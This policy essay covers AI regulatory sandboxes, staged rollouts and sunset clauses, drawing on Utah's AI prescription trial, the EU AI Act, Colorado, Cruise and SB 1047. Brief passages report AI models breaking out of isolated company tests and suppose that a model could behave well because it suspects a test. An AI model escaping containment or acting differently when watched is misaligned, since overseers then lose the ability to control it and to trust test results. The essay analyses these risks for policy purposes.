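The prescription trial has produced much more data. Doctronic, a health technology company, proposed that its AI system renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician had already written. Patients confirm that they are in Utah, choose from about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, answer some questions and pay $4. The system cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived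 the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

The trial loosens human supervision in three phases. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before they go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they are sent. Then the system works alone, except when its rules require it to call a clinician. The office must approve the move to the second phase.

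The original, looser terms let the system advance after 250 renewals in total, so 250 renewals of common blood pressure pills could have qualified it to handle drugs it had rarely renewed.

### The medical board objects

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it, and asked the state to suspend the trial. The state refused a day later, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) set out its reply. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), its main reason was that a doctor was still reviewing every decision. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, though the state did not give their overall conclusions.

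Alan Smith, the board's chair, told a meeting in March, "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths." Many safety laws have come about in response to disasters. A sandbox should make it less likely that the state acts only after one, because the state collects reports throughout the trial and can stop it without passing a bill.

The board did get some changes. The state removed the drugs butalbital and flecainide from the list, and the board set up a working group that now meets with the office regularly. When Nolla Health applied to prescribe acne treatments, it met with the board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

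Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), by contrast, presents the objections as doctors resisting cheaper care. Doctors do have an interest in keeping control of prescribing, but their concerns about particular drugs may still be valid, and the state acted on some of them.

### What the prescription trial found

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in its status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It also reported that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

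TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the five-month figures. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and the others too cautious.

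Out of 100 requests, the system would recommend renewing about 72, and doctors would want more information before approving six or seven of those. It would refer the other 28 patients, about nine of them unnecessarily. The unnecessary referrals would waste time, but the six or seven renewals are more worrying because no doctor would check them first in the final phase.

A 91% agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors agree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the office prepared for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed among themselves. This comparison is much more useful, but the reviewers judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could miss the same things it missed.

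Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found no public evidence that the system could see patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some medicines on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make access to patients' health records a condition of the trial. The office's slides list better requirements on records among the improvements to the trial.

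The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained data that Doctronic had given the state, which showed 2,317 requests from January to September 2026. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both reviewing doctors disagreed with the system. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state is checking the data with ten volunteer clinicians.

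This is a small sample for judging safety. If 600 renewals cause no serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be about one in 200, since the usual upper limit is three divided by the number of trials. Showing that serious harm is rarer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without one case. The requests also covered about 190 medicines, or roughly 12 each on average, so a problem with one drug could easily have gone unnoticed. The results support continuing a supervised trial but do not show that the system can safely work alone.

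The state doesn't yet know what would have happened to these patients without the trial. Some would have seen a doctor, who might have noticed a new problem, while others would have run out of pills. To help answer that question, the state could randomly assign volunteers to AI or ordinary renewal and compare their missed doses and hospital visits, since agreement between doctors and the software doesn't show how patients would have fared without it.

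### What returned to the legislature

On 24 November 2026 the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of system. An assistive system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and a licensed clinician decides whether to act. A directive system acts under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews the action. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

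The draft counts review as meaningful only if a clinician assesses each output for the individual patient before it reaches them, and has the power to reject it. Checking a sample of outputs, or checking them afterwards, does not count. By this definition, the later phases of the prescription trial have no meaningful review.

Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a sandbox agreement, and no agreement could waive liability for malpractice. Patients could sue whoever controls such a system, including its developer, much as they can sue a healthcare provider. These rules respond to a dispute over liability in the trial. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, had said the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injured patients.

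The trial gave legislators specific questions about review and liability, and a draft meant to answer them. It has not yet shown whether autonomous renewal is safe. The draft has no bill number, and the office is still asking for comments.

### Other sandboxes for AI

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one national AI sandbox, though several states may share one. In May 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the deadline by a year, to 2 August 2027. A firm and the national authority agree on a plan, and the authority gives guidance while the firm develops and tests its system. The authority then writes an exit report, which the firm can use to help show that its product meets the act's requirements.

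The EU's approach gives firms less freedom than Utah's. The act continues to apply, but a firm that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not face administrative fines for breaking the act. The firm must still pay for damage it causes to others. An authority can suspend a test if a serious risk cannot be reduced. It must also publish annual reports on what it learns.

A Spanish royal decree in November 2023 created a sandbox where companies could practise meeting the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems before the rules applied. Officials selected 12 systems in 2025, and that December the Spanish AI supervision agency published 16 guides based partly on the exercise. The guides can help companies that did not take part comply with the rules, but they do not show whether compliance makes people safer.

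Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, the state's Department of Information Resources can let a company test an AI system for up to 36 months without a licence or other authorisation that state law would normally require. Companies report to the department every quarter, and the department reports to the legislature each year. The department cannot waive the act's prohibitions, such as those on AI built to encourage self-harm.

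At the federal level, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. Companies would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal rules that hold back their AI products. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The agency that enforces a rule would have 90 days to review an application, and if it did not respond, it would be treated as having no objection. Companies would have to describe the risks and how they would reduce them, and report harmful incidents within 72 hours.

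That default favours applicants, because an understaffed agency could let a waiver through by missing a deadline, whereas in Utah a waiver takes effect only when the regulating agency signs it. A ten-year waiver is also hard to describe as a trial, since it could outlast the products it covers, the officials who approved it and several Congresses.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency opened Britain's AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices, in 2024 to find out where existing device rules fit AI poorly. The agency chose five technologies for the first round, including one that used AI to help write the summary section of radiology reports, and seven for the second. The Airlock has looked at questions such as how to detect invented statements in AI output and how to monitor products after release. It gives companies advice and a controlled place to gather evidence,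 but does not exempt them from the rules.

| Scheme | Relief for firms | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | State rules named in an agreement | 12 months, plus two extensions of 12 |
| EU AI Act, Article 57 | No fines if firms follow the plan in good faith | Set in each plan |
| Spain | None; practice before the rules apply | Decree lasts up to 36 months |
| Texas | State licences and some other rules | 36 months, with extensions for good cause |
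| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Federal rules | Two years, with renewals up to ten |
| AI Airlock | None | Set for each round |

Utah and Texas can waive only their own laws. A company whose main obstacle is federal would gain little from a state waiver unless federal officials chose not to intervene, as they did with Doctronic. Cruz's bill would fill that gap.

### Evidence from Britain's financial sandbox

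The best-known study of a sandbox's effects concerns finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a sandbox in 2016 in which new financial firms could test products on a limited number of customers. The FCA admitted firms in batches and accepted 50 of the 146 applications it received for the first two.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, used the fact that firms joined the sandbox at different times to compare changes in their fundraising after entry with those of firms that had not entered. They found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entry, and that their chance of raising any rose by about half, so a 10% chance would become about 15%. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

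The researchers suggest two explanations. Supervision may lower the cost of dealing with regulation, and it may give investors information about firms they could not otherwise judge. The larger effects on small and young firms fit the second explanation, since investors know least about them.

The comparison over time only partly solves the selection problem. The FCA chose firms that it thought innovative and ready to test, and investors may have liked the same qualities. A firm may also apply just as its business is improving. Because firms joined at different times, the comparison helps researchers separate the sandbox's effect from general changes in the market, but it cannot fully rule out the effect of a firm's own good timing.

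The estimate covers only funding, survival and patents, so even if it is exactly right, it does not show how many customers lost money, were misled or received a better service. Some safety benefit is plausible, because the FCA could require changes before a wider launch. But a firm might equally raise more money because investors treat admission as official approval. Utah's statute says that participation is not an endorsement, though a patient or investor may not read it.

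The comparison with AI is therefore quite loose. The study is good evidence that a legislature can use a sandbox to help young companies, but it provides very little evidence on whether a sandbox reduces harm. Utah's medical data come closer to measuring safety, though they have no comparison group.

### Criticisms and replies

Companies choose whether to apply, and careful companies may be more willing to open their records to a regulator, so a good result could be weak evidence about their competitors. Companies also choose where to apply. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that Utah had the "most mature AI sandbox" and was friendly to technology.

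Self-selection can also affect which subjects a legislature learns about. Utah's office had about 40 new healthcare proposals to review, each from somebody who wanted to offer a product. Victims of fake images or biased hiring software have nothing to put into a sandbox, so a legislature that relied on one would hear mostly about rules that companies find inconvenient. Utah reduces this problem by letting the office choose subjects for its learning agenda, and the legislature also passed a law on deepfakes in 2026. For products that many firms want to sell, the eventual law could require every firm to report the same data, which would test whether the first results hold more widely.

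Sandboxes keep samples small partly to limit harm. Drug regulators accept small early trials for the same reason, but they require larger ones before approval. A sandbox becomes a problem when officials move straight from the small trial to general use. Nolla's acne trial, for example, requires review before treatment for the first 100 patients and weekly review of every case for the next 400. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. That seems defensible for creams whose usual side effects are redness and dryness, but it would be a poor model for heart drugs.

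Regulatory capture is harder to rule out. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is supposed to encourage AI deployment as well as supervise it, and officials who have promoted a trial may hesitate to stop it. When the state announced three more clinical trials in October 2026, Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the act that created the office, said that "doom and gloom" made people overlook AI's promise, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Much of the office's information also comes from the companies, and it treats application materials as protected records, according to its *Contact Us* page.

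The state has responded by bringing in more outsiders. Its healthcare advisory group includes an investor, but also Mello and a legislator from the minority party. Outside evaluators will review new proposals, and the agreements are public. These are useful checks, though the public still learned the most informative count of Doctronic's results from investigative journalists. Routinely publishing the monthly reports would be a stronger safeguard.

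Critics also worry that temporary waivers become permanent. According to the office, Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, but Nonalgorithmic described the trial as still running on 1 December, so the office seems to have extended it. Once thousands of patients depend on a service, it is harder to end, and the company can point to those patients when it asks for more time. Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

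Others want to make such services permanent by law. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft model bill posted by ALEC, a group that prepares legislation for American states, would recognise AI services as a type of healthcare provider. Doctronic's founders have held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, so other states may adopt the practice before Utah has good evidence about it.

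Supporters can fairly reply that a successful trial should lead to a lasting rule, since otherwise companies would have little reason to take part and the legislature little reason to learn. The objection is to trials that become permanent through renewals nobody debates. Utah's three-year limit helps by preventing officials from renewing indefinitely. If that limit still applies under the 2027 draft, a company running an autonomous system would eventually have to stop, bring back full review, or persuade legislators to change the law. A trial would be even less likely to become permanent without debate if the agreement stated beforehand which results would end it.

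### Which AI risks fit

The office says it is less willing to try something "the greater the harm from a wrong answer" and the harder the harm is to reverse. Acne creams pass this test easily, and routine renewals of some medicines pass with supervision. Customer service, tutoring and simple legal help could also pass, provided that users know they are taking part and can reach a person.

Sandboxes are only partly suited to hiring software. A regulator could let employers run a tool alongside human recruiters, with no say in decisions, and compare the selection rates for men and women. But a few small employers would not produce enough applicants to distinguish bias from chance, and a vendor that suspects its software is biased has no reason to volunteer. An audit duty that clearly defines who must comply would reach more of these vendors.

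Fake intimate images do not fit a regulatory sandbox, although the harm is well documented. The victims are not the users of the apps that make the images, no legitimate test needs to create new victims, and the apps' makers are unlikely to ask for supervision. Legislators can still pilot a response on a small scale. They might fund a reporting service in some school districts, introduce it later in others, and compare how quickly platforms remove the images.

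Slow or industry-wide harms are also hard to detect in a sandbox. Loss of skill through reliance on AI may take years to appear, longer than most sandboxes last. Job losses depend on what happens when a whole industry adopts a tool. A trial in one firm might show no dismissals there, even if the firm took business from competitors who then cut staff.

A catastrophe caused by a frontier model meets almost none of the criteria for a bounded problem. The possible victims include people who never agreed to the test, the damage may cross borders, and a state cannot reverse mass deaths by ending an agreement. The test might also not stay contained. In 2026, models in companies' supposedly isolated tests broke into outside systems.

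Regulators cannot use a sandbox to discover whether a dangerous system causes a catastrophe, but they can use one to test limited parts of the response to catastrophic risk. They could ask a few developers to try an incident report form, see whether outside evaluators can reproduce the developers' safety tests, or time how long a company takes to shut off a model's internet access in a drill. If the form was confusing or the drill went badly, officials could change the procedure and try again without having exposed the public to a more dangerous model.

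## Staged rollouts and laws that expire

A sandbox limits the harm from a mistake by testing a product on a few people. Legislators who have already decided to regulate can also limit that harm with a staged rollout, which introduces a rule or product in steps, each with its own date or condition.

Legislators can set different starting dates for different parts of a law. This saves time because one bill replaces several, but affected companies can use the interval to lobby for a delay, and every delay takes another bill. Legislators can also let an agency widen a company's permission as evidence comes in. This probably saves the most time, because officials make the later decisions, though legislators then depend on what the agency knows. They can also add a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Doubters may accept a temporary law more readily, but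 renewing it takes time in a later session, when legislators may be busy with something else.

### The EU's moving dates

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages over three years. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the timetable after a July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rules | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
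|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those makers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users they are dealing with AI, disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
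| Ban on systems that make fake intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models already apply, including extra duties for the largest models, whose possible harms are mostly speculative. Researchers can at least partly measure bias in hiring tools, but employers and software vendors have until December 2027 to meet the rules on those tools. However, the order of these dates is weak evidence that EU lawmakers thought hiring bias less important. A handful of companies make the largest models, and one office in Brussels supervises them. The high-risk rules, which include those on hiring tools, cover thousands of firms. They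 also need technical standards and a working authority in every member state, and both were late.

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. According to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Commission Executive Vice President Henna Virkkunen said it was "not about backing down from the rules" but about having standards and guidelines ready first. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought companies could not in practice have met the original date. Raposo (2026), however, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time, because the act still demands too much of high-risk systems. If that is right, the same dispute will return before December 2027.

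The delay used up legislative time, but it also gave lawmakers a chance to act on another risk. The Council approved the amendment on 29 June (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*), and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Almost everyone involved needed it to pass before those rules started, so it worked much like a must-pass bill, and lawmakers used it to add the ban on fake intimate images, a subject with identifiable victims.

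The delay can leave the public without the new protections for longer than the 16 extra months. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules take effect, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that begins selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore go on selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design does not change.

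Lawmakers also set fixed start dates instead of having the rules take effect when the standards are ready. If another standard were late, they would have to either enforce rules that companies cannot easily follow or pass another delay. Tying the start to the standards would avoid a new vote, but it would let the people who write the standards, many of whom work for the affected companies, postpone the law by working slowly.

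### The Colorado law that never took effect

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in the United States. It dealt with algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats people unfairly because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Companies that used AI for important decisions about jobs, loans or housing would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination, assess their systems every year and report any discrimination they found to the state's attorney general within 90 days.

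Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but publicly asked legislators to revise it before it took effect on 1 February 2026. They failed to agree on a revision in the 2025 regular session. That August, in a special session called mainly to close a budget gap, they agreed only to delay the law until 30 June 2026. Polis then set up a working group. According to The National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), legislators adopted the group's plan largely intact, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

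Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what the legislature dropped: the duty of care, the risk management programme, the yearly assessments and the reports to the attorney general. The legislature also removed the legal defence for companies that followed a recognised safety framework, which penalises firms that prepared early.

The new law focuses on the person affected by a decision. A company must give notice before automated software materially influences a decision in one of seven areas, including employment. If the decision goes against the person, the company must explain the software's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong personal data and, where commercially reasonable, have the decision reviewed by someone with the authority to overrule the software. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation,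 but individuals cannot sue under the law, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

Colorado has replaced what McCubbins and Schwartz called "police patrol" oversight, which relies on regular checks, with "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints. Colorado's approach could produce more complaints than New York City's hiring law did, because companies must tell rejected applicants about the software. But a single complaint cannot show a gap between groups' selection rates, and Colorado no longer requires companies to check for such gaps every year. Companies must keep records for three years, so the attorney general might be able to work out the rates after a complaint.

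The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Supporters of the replacement can reply that a narrower law that takes effect protects more people than a broader one that legislators keep postponing.

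Even the 2027 date is uncertain. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the original law, and a federal court, with the parties' agreement, has barred the attorney general from starting enforcement for a set period. Public comment on the detailed rules closed only on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups complained about how little time was left.

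Legislators therefore worked on the subject in 2024, twice in 2025 and again in 2026, before the law had applied to a single company. Those years produced no evidence about whether the original duties would have reduced discrimination. New York City's law was badly designed, but it was in force long enough for researchers to find its faults.

A distant starting date also weakens a law politically. During the wait, companies can see what compliance will cost, but nobody has yet benefited from the protection, so nobody would notice losing it. That may be a reason to start soon with a few duties that are cheap to meet.

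### Driverless cars in California

In 2012, California's legislature required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for self-driving cars. Since then, officials have made most of the decisions about what each company may do.

Under the rules in force in 2023, a company began by testing with a trained driver behind the wheel. To test without one, it had to keep a communication link to each car and give the emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars. A further permit, for deployment, allowed the public to use them. A company that wanted to carry passengers also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which decided separately whether it could carry them without a driver and whether it could charge them.

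Companies had to report collisions during testing within ten days. Every year they also reported their test miles and each "disengagement", when the software gave up control or a human took over. Disengagements are a poor basis for comparing companies, because a company that tests on difficult streets will probably have more of them. The requirement covered only testing, so the DMV did not get these figures for cars in full commercial use.

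Collecting enough miles to judge safety is harder still. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Driving to Safety* (2016), by the RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about twelve and a half years. Regulators have to widen permits long before that, so they rely on minor crashes and on how a company behaves.

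Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, moved through these steps quickly. In 2021 the DMV let it operate commercially in parts of San Francisco from 10 pm to 6 am, at no more than 30 miles an hour and not in heavy fog or rain. In August 2023 the Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. City officials had objected, and the fire department had recorded dozens of times when driverless cars got in its way. About a week later a Cruise taxi and a fire engine collided, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet.

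On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. It called the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown officials video only of the initial impact and stop, but Cruise disputed this.

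This was a fairly successful test of whether a state can reverse a step. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the accident, without taking up any legislative time. Cruise could still test with drivers, Waymo kept its permits, and the state did not have to decide whether driverless cars in general were a good idea. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

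But the suspension could not undo the woman's injuries, and officials were slower to act because they did not at first know about the dragging. The arrangement also relied on Cruise controlling every car and being able to take them all off the road at once. A developer that lets people download its model can't withdraw every copy, because the copies are on other people's computers.

### Three years without state laws

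The draft Great American AI Act would have preempted, for three years, state laws about how developers build AI models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office applies this sunset clause to the preemption but not to the federal safety duties, so states would have regained their powers while the duties continued.

A draft statute by Ball (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, had already proposed a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The sponsors of the House draft were also responding to a recent defeat. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on a much wider range of state AI laws cut it to five years before the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill.

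Trahan's office said the three-year limit on the ban on state laws was a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged on this issue". This is an unusual reason, since most sponsors would like to finish with a subject. The argument has some force because states could legislate again if the ban lapsed, whereas people lose protection when a protective law lapses. Companies that want one national rule would have to win a second vote, and since most bills fail, states would probably get their powers back.

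State lawmakers were not reassured. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that the technology industry would use it in court to strike down state measures. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the letter, telling a panel in December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". He called the states "laboratories of democracy". A ban on state experiments does seem at odds with a learning period, since Congress would have fewer results to learn from when the three years were up.

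Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied on the same panel that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most. This supports a national standard but makes a temporary one look less attractive, because a company that expects state rules to return in three years has to plan for both.

Courts might also have spent much of the three years deciding what the clause meant. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a state could probably still regulate how companies offer chatbots to the public. But if a chatbot law required a company to train its model differently before release, the company could argue that the law regulated development.

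Research on sunset clauses gives Congress some reason for caution. In *Sunset* (1990), the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed state laws that end agencies unless legislators renew them. Colorado adopted the first in 1976, and 35 other states followed, but about a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs by the time he wrote, partly because the reviews took so much time and money. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen was more favourable in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), arguing that temporary laws let a legislature act under uncertainty and revise its decision when it knows more. Rebecca Kysar, writing about temporary tax breaks in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), argued that they give politicians repeated chances to extract support from the groups that want a renewal. These accounts are compatible, because a sunset clause is useful if somebody collects evidence before the deadline and otherwise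 mostly leads to more lobbying.

The House draft included a renewal that Congress had failed to settle. It would have extended to 2035 a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks, which was due to end in 2025. Congress let the law lapse during the October 2025 government shutdown, then revived it for only a few months. The law had broad support, but its supporters still had to find a bill to attach the renewal to.

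The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) of the FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 successor for safety rules, describes a narrower ban on new state duties. The ban covers developers' transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports, and the summary lists no end date for it. Trahan's November rewrite would displace only weaker state laws. States could then respond to a new danger without waiting for a federal ban to expire, which would remove much of the need for a sunset clause.

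### When there may be no smaller warning

Staged rollouts work if early problems resemble smaller versions of later ones. Cruise's cars injured one person and obstructed fire engines before the company had thousands of cars on the road. Catastrophic risks from frontier models may not follow that pattern. A model could behave well on small tasks because it could not do serious damage or because it recognised it was being tested, and its first clear failure could come after a large jump in ability.

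The steps may also start too late. Most proposals focus on public release, but a company can use a new model internally for months before that, including to help build the next one, and the risk grows during that time. Still, the break-ins during testing that companies disclosed in July 2026 were smaller warnings, so a catastrophe would not necessarily come without any.

Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposal would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, though he opposes a general pause. In a June essay, he had compared AI regulation to the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs, which authorities test before the public uses them. The wait goes further than those comparisons because it applies to the developer's own use of its product.

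One attraction of an automatic wait is that it needs no proof of danger. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model, but only after determining that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90, so officials would have up to 135 days before they needed a fresh finding to continue. They could never issue the order if a danger gave no sign they could point to, whereas an automatic wait would at least guarantee them time to look for one.

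It is much less clear whether 90 days is long enough. Anthropic took until September 2026 to find a break-in that had happened in January, and a model released after a 90-day wait would have been in use for months by then. In 90 days, testers who already know what to look for could do many useful tests, for example by trying to provoke the model into sabotaging code. But they could not learn much about failures that appear only after long use, or rule out that the model was behaving well because it suspected a test.

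The opposite objection is that the wait would slow development too much. Suppose a lab produces a much stronger model every six months. A 90-day wait would take up half of that interval, though researchers could do other work in the meantime. If AI shortened the interval to one month, the same wait would lengthen it to four. The rule would therefore slow development most when progress was fastest, as its supporters intend. But that is also when a company would gain most from dividing one large improvement into several small ones or insisting that its model was not "much stronger". Legislators would need a definition of "much stronger" that outsiders could check.

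A foreign competitor would not have to wait either. A lab with a one-year lead would still be ahead after a 90-day delay, but several delays in a row might erase its lead unless other governments adopted the same rule. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture fits this part of the plan less well than it fits mandatory audits, because only companies that had built a much stronger model would have to wait, which would give the others time to catch up.

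Congress could not write new rules during the wait. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei's complaint in June that legislation "moves very slowly". If a 60-day wait had begun when Congress returned on 14 September 2026, most of it would have passed while members were campaigning. An agency would need the power to extend the wait before it began, so Congress would have to spend time granting that power beforehand.

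The law would also have to state how the wait ends. If it ends automatically, a lab could do very little testing and then proceed. If it ends only when an independent evaluator is satisfied, it resembles California's permits and would probably protect people better. But an evaluator who was never satisfied could turn the wait into a ban. Congress could let the evaluator extend the wait for a limited period and require a written finding for each extension.

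## Testing and reporting duties for risks that cannot yet be counted

A waiting period is useful only if somebody examines the model before the period ends, and the model's developer holds most of the evidence. Legislators can require developers to collect that evidence and hand it over. This suits speculative risks better than a sandbox does, because legislators need not expose the public to a trial or agree on how likely a catastrophe is. It is also one answer to the evidence dilemma, in which proof arrives too slowly for lawmakers to wait for it.

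### What each duty would reveal

In a published safety plan, a developer describes the dangers it tests for, the results that would worry it, and how it would respond. Outsiders can compare companies' plans and notice if one lowers its standards. But a plan only states what the developer intends to do, and it contains no evidence about how a model behaves.

Incident reports describe events that have already happened, so they could gradually make a speculative risk measurable if officials also knew how much the AI systems involved were used.

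Outside auditors can read internal records and interview staff. They can check whether a company followed its plan, or take on the harder task of judging whether the plan was good enough, which requires an opinion about the danger itself.

Employees may know about a test the company never ran or a result nobody wrote down, and an auditor would find neither in the files. Whistleblower protection makes employees more likely to come forward. They can be mistaken, so their reports are mainly a reason to ask the company for specific records.

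An official's power to stop a model produces little evidence by itself, though a company that wants an order lifted has a strong reason to provide evidence. The power can also make companies less candid, because an honest report might lead the official to block a release.

### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

California's first attempt, SB 1047, included most of these measures. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down completely (Digital Trends, *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*). The Hill reported that developers would also have had to run safety tests before release. According to Michigan Public (2024), the bill would have made companies liable for harm their models caused.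 It would also have set up a state Board of Frontier Models.

Supporters thought the bill modest. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, writes that it mainly required developers to have a safety plan, publish it and follow it. He argues that people can use a general-purpose model for anything once it is public, and that its developer cannot take back downloaded copies, so precautions have to come before release. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who saw little evidence of the danger, opposed the bill, and AI companies lobbied against it. Governor Gavin Newsom had said publicly that he worried about a "chilling effect" on small developers.

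In his veto message, which Mowshowitz reprints, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models. He argued that this might give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models could prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, such as one involving critical decisions or sensitive data, and that it was not based on an empirical study of where AI systems were heading. Newsom said California should not wait for a catastrophe, but contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

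In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide. Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's argument about small models, since a bill that also covered small developers would have met more resistance. He suspected that the real reason for the veto was lobbying or presidential ambitions. Nobody outside the governor's office can check that, but the bill Newsom signed a year later is some evidence of which objections mattered.

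### The working group and SB 53

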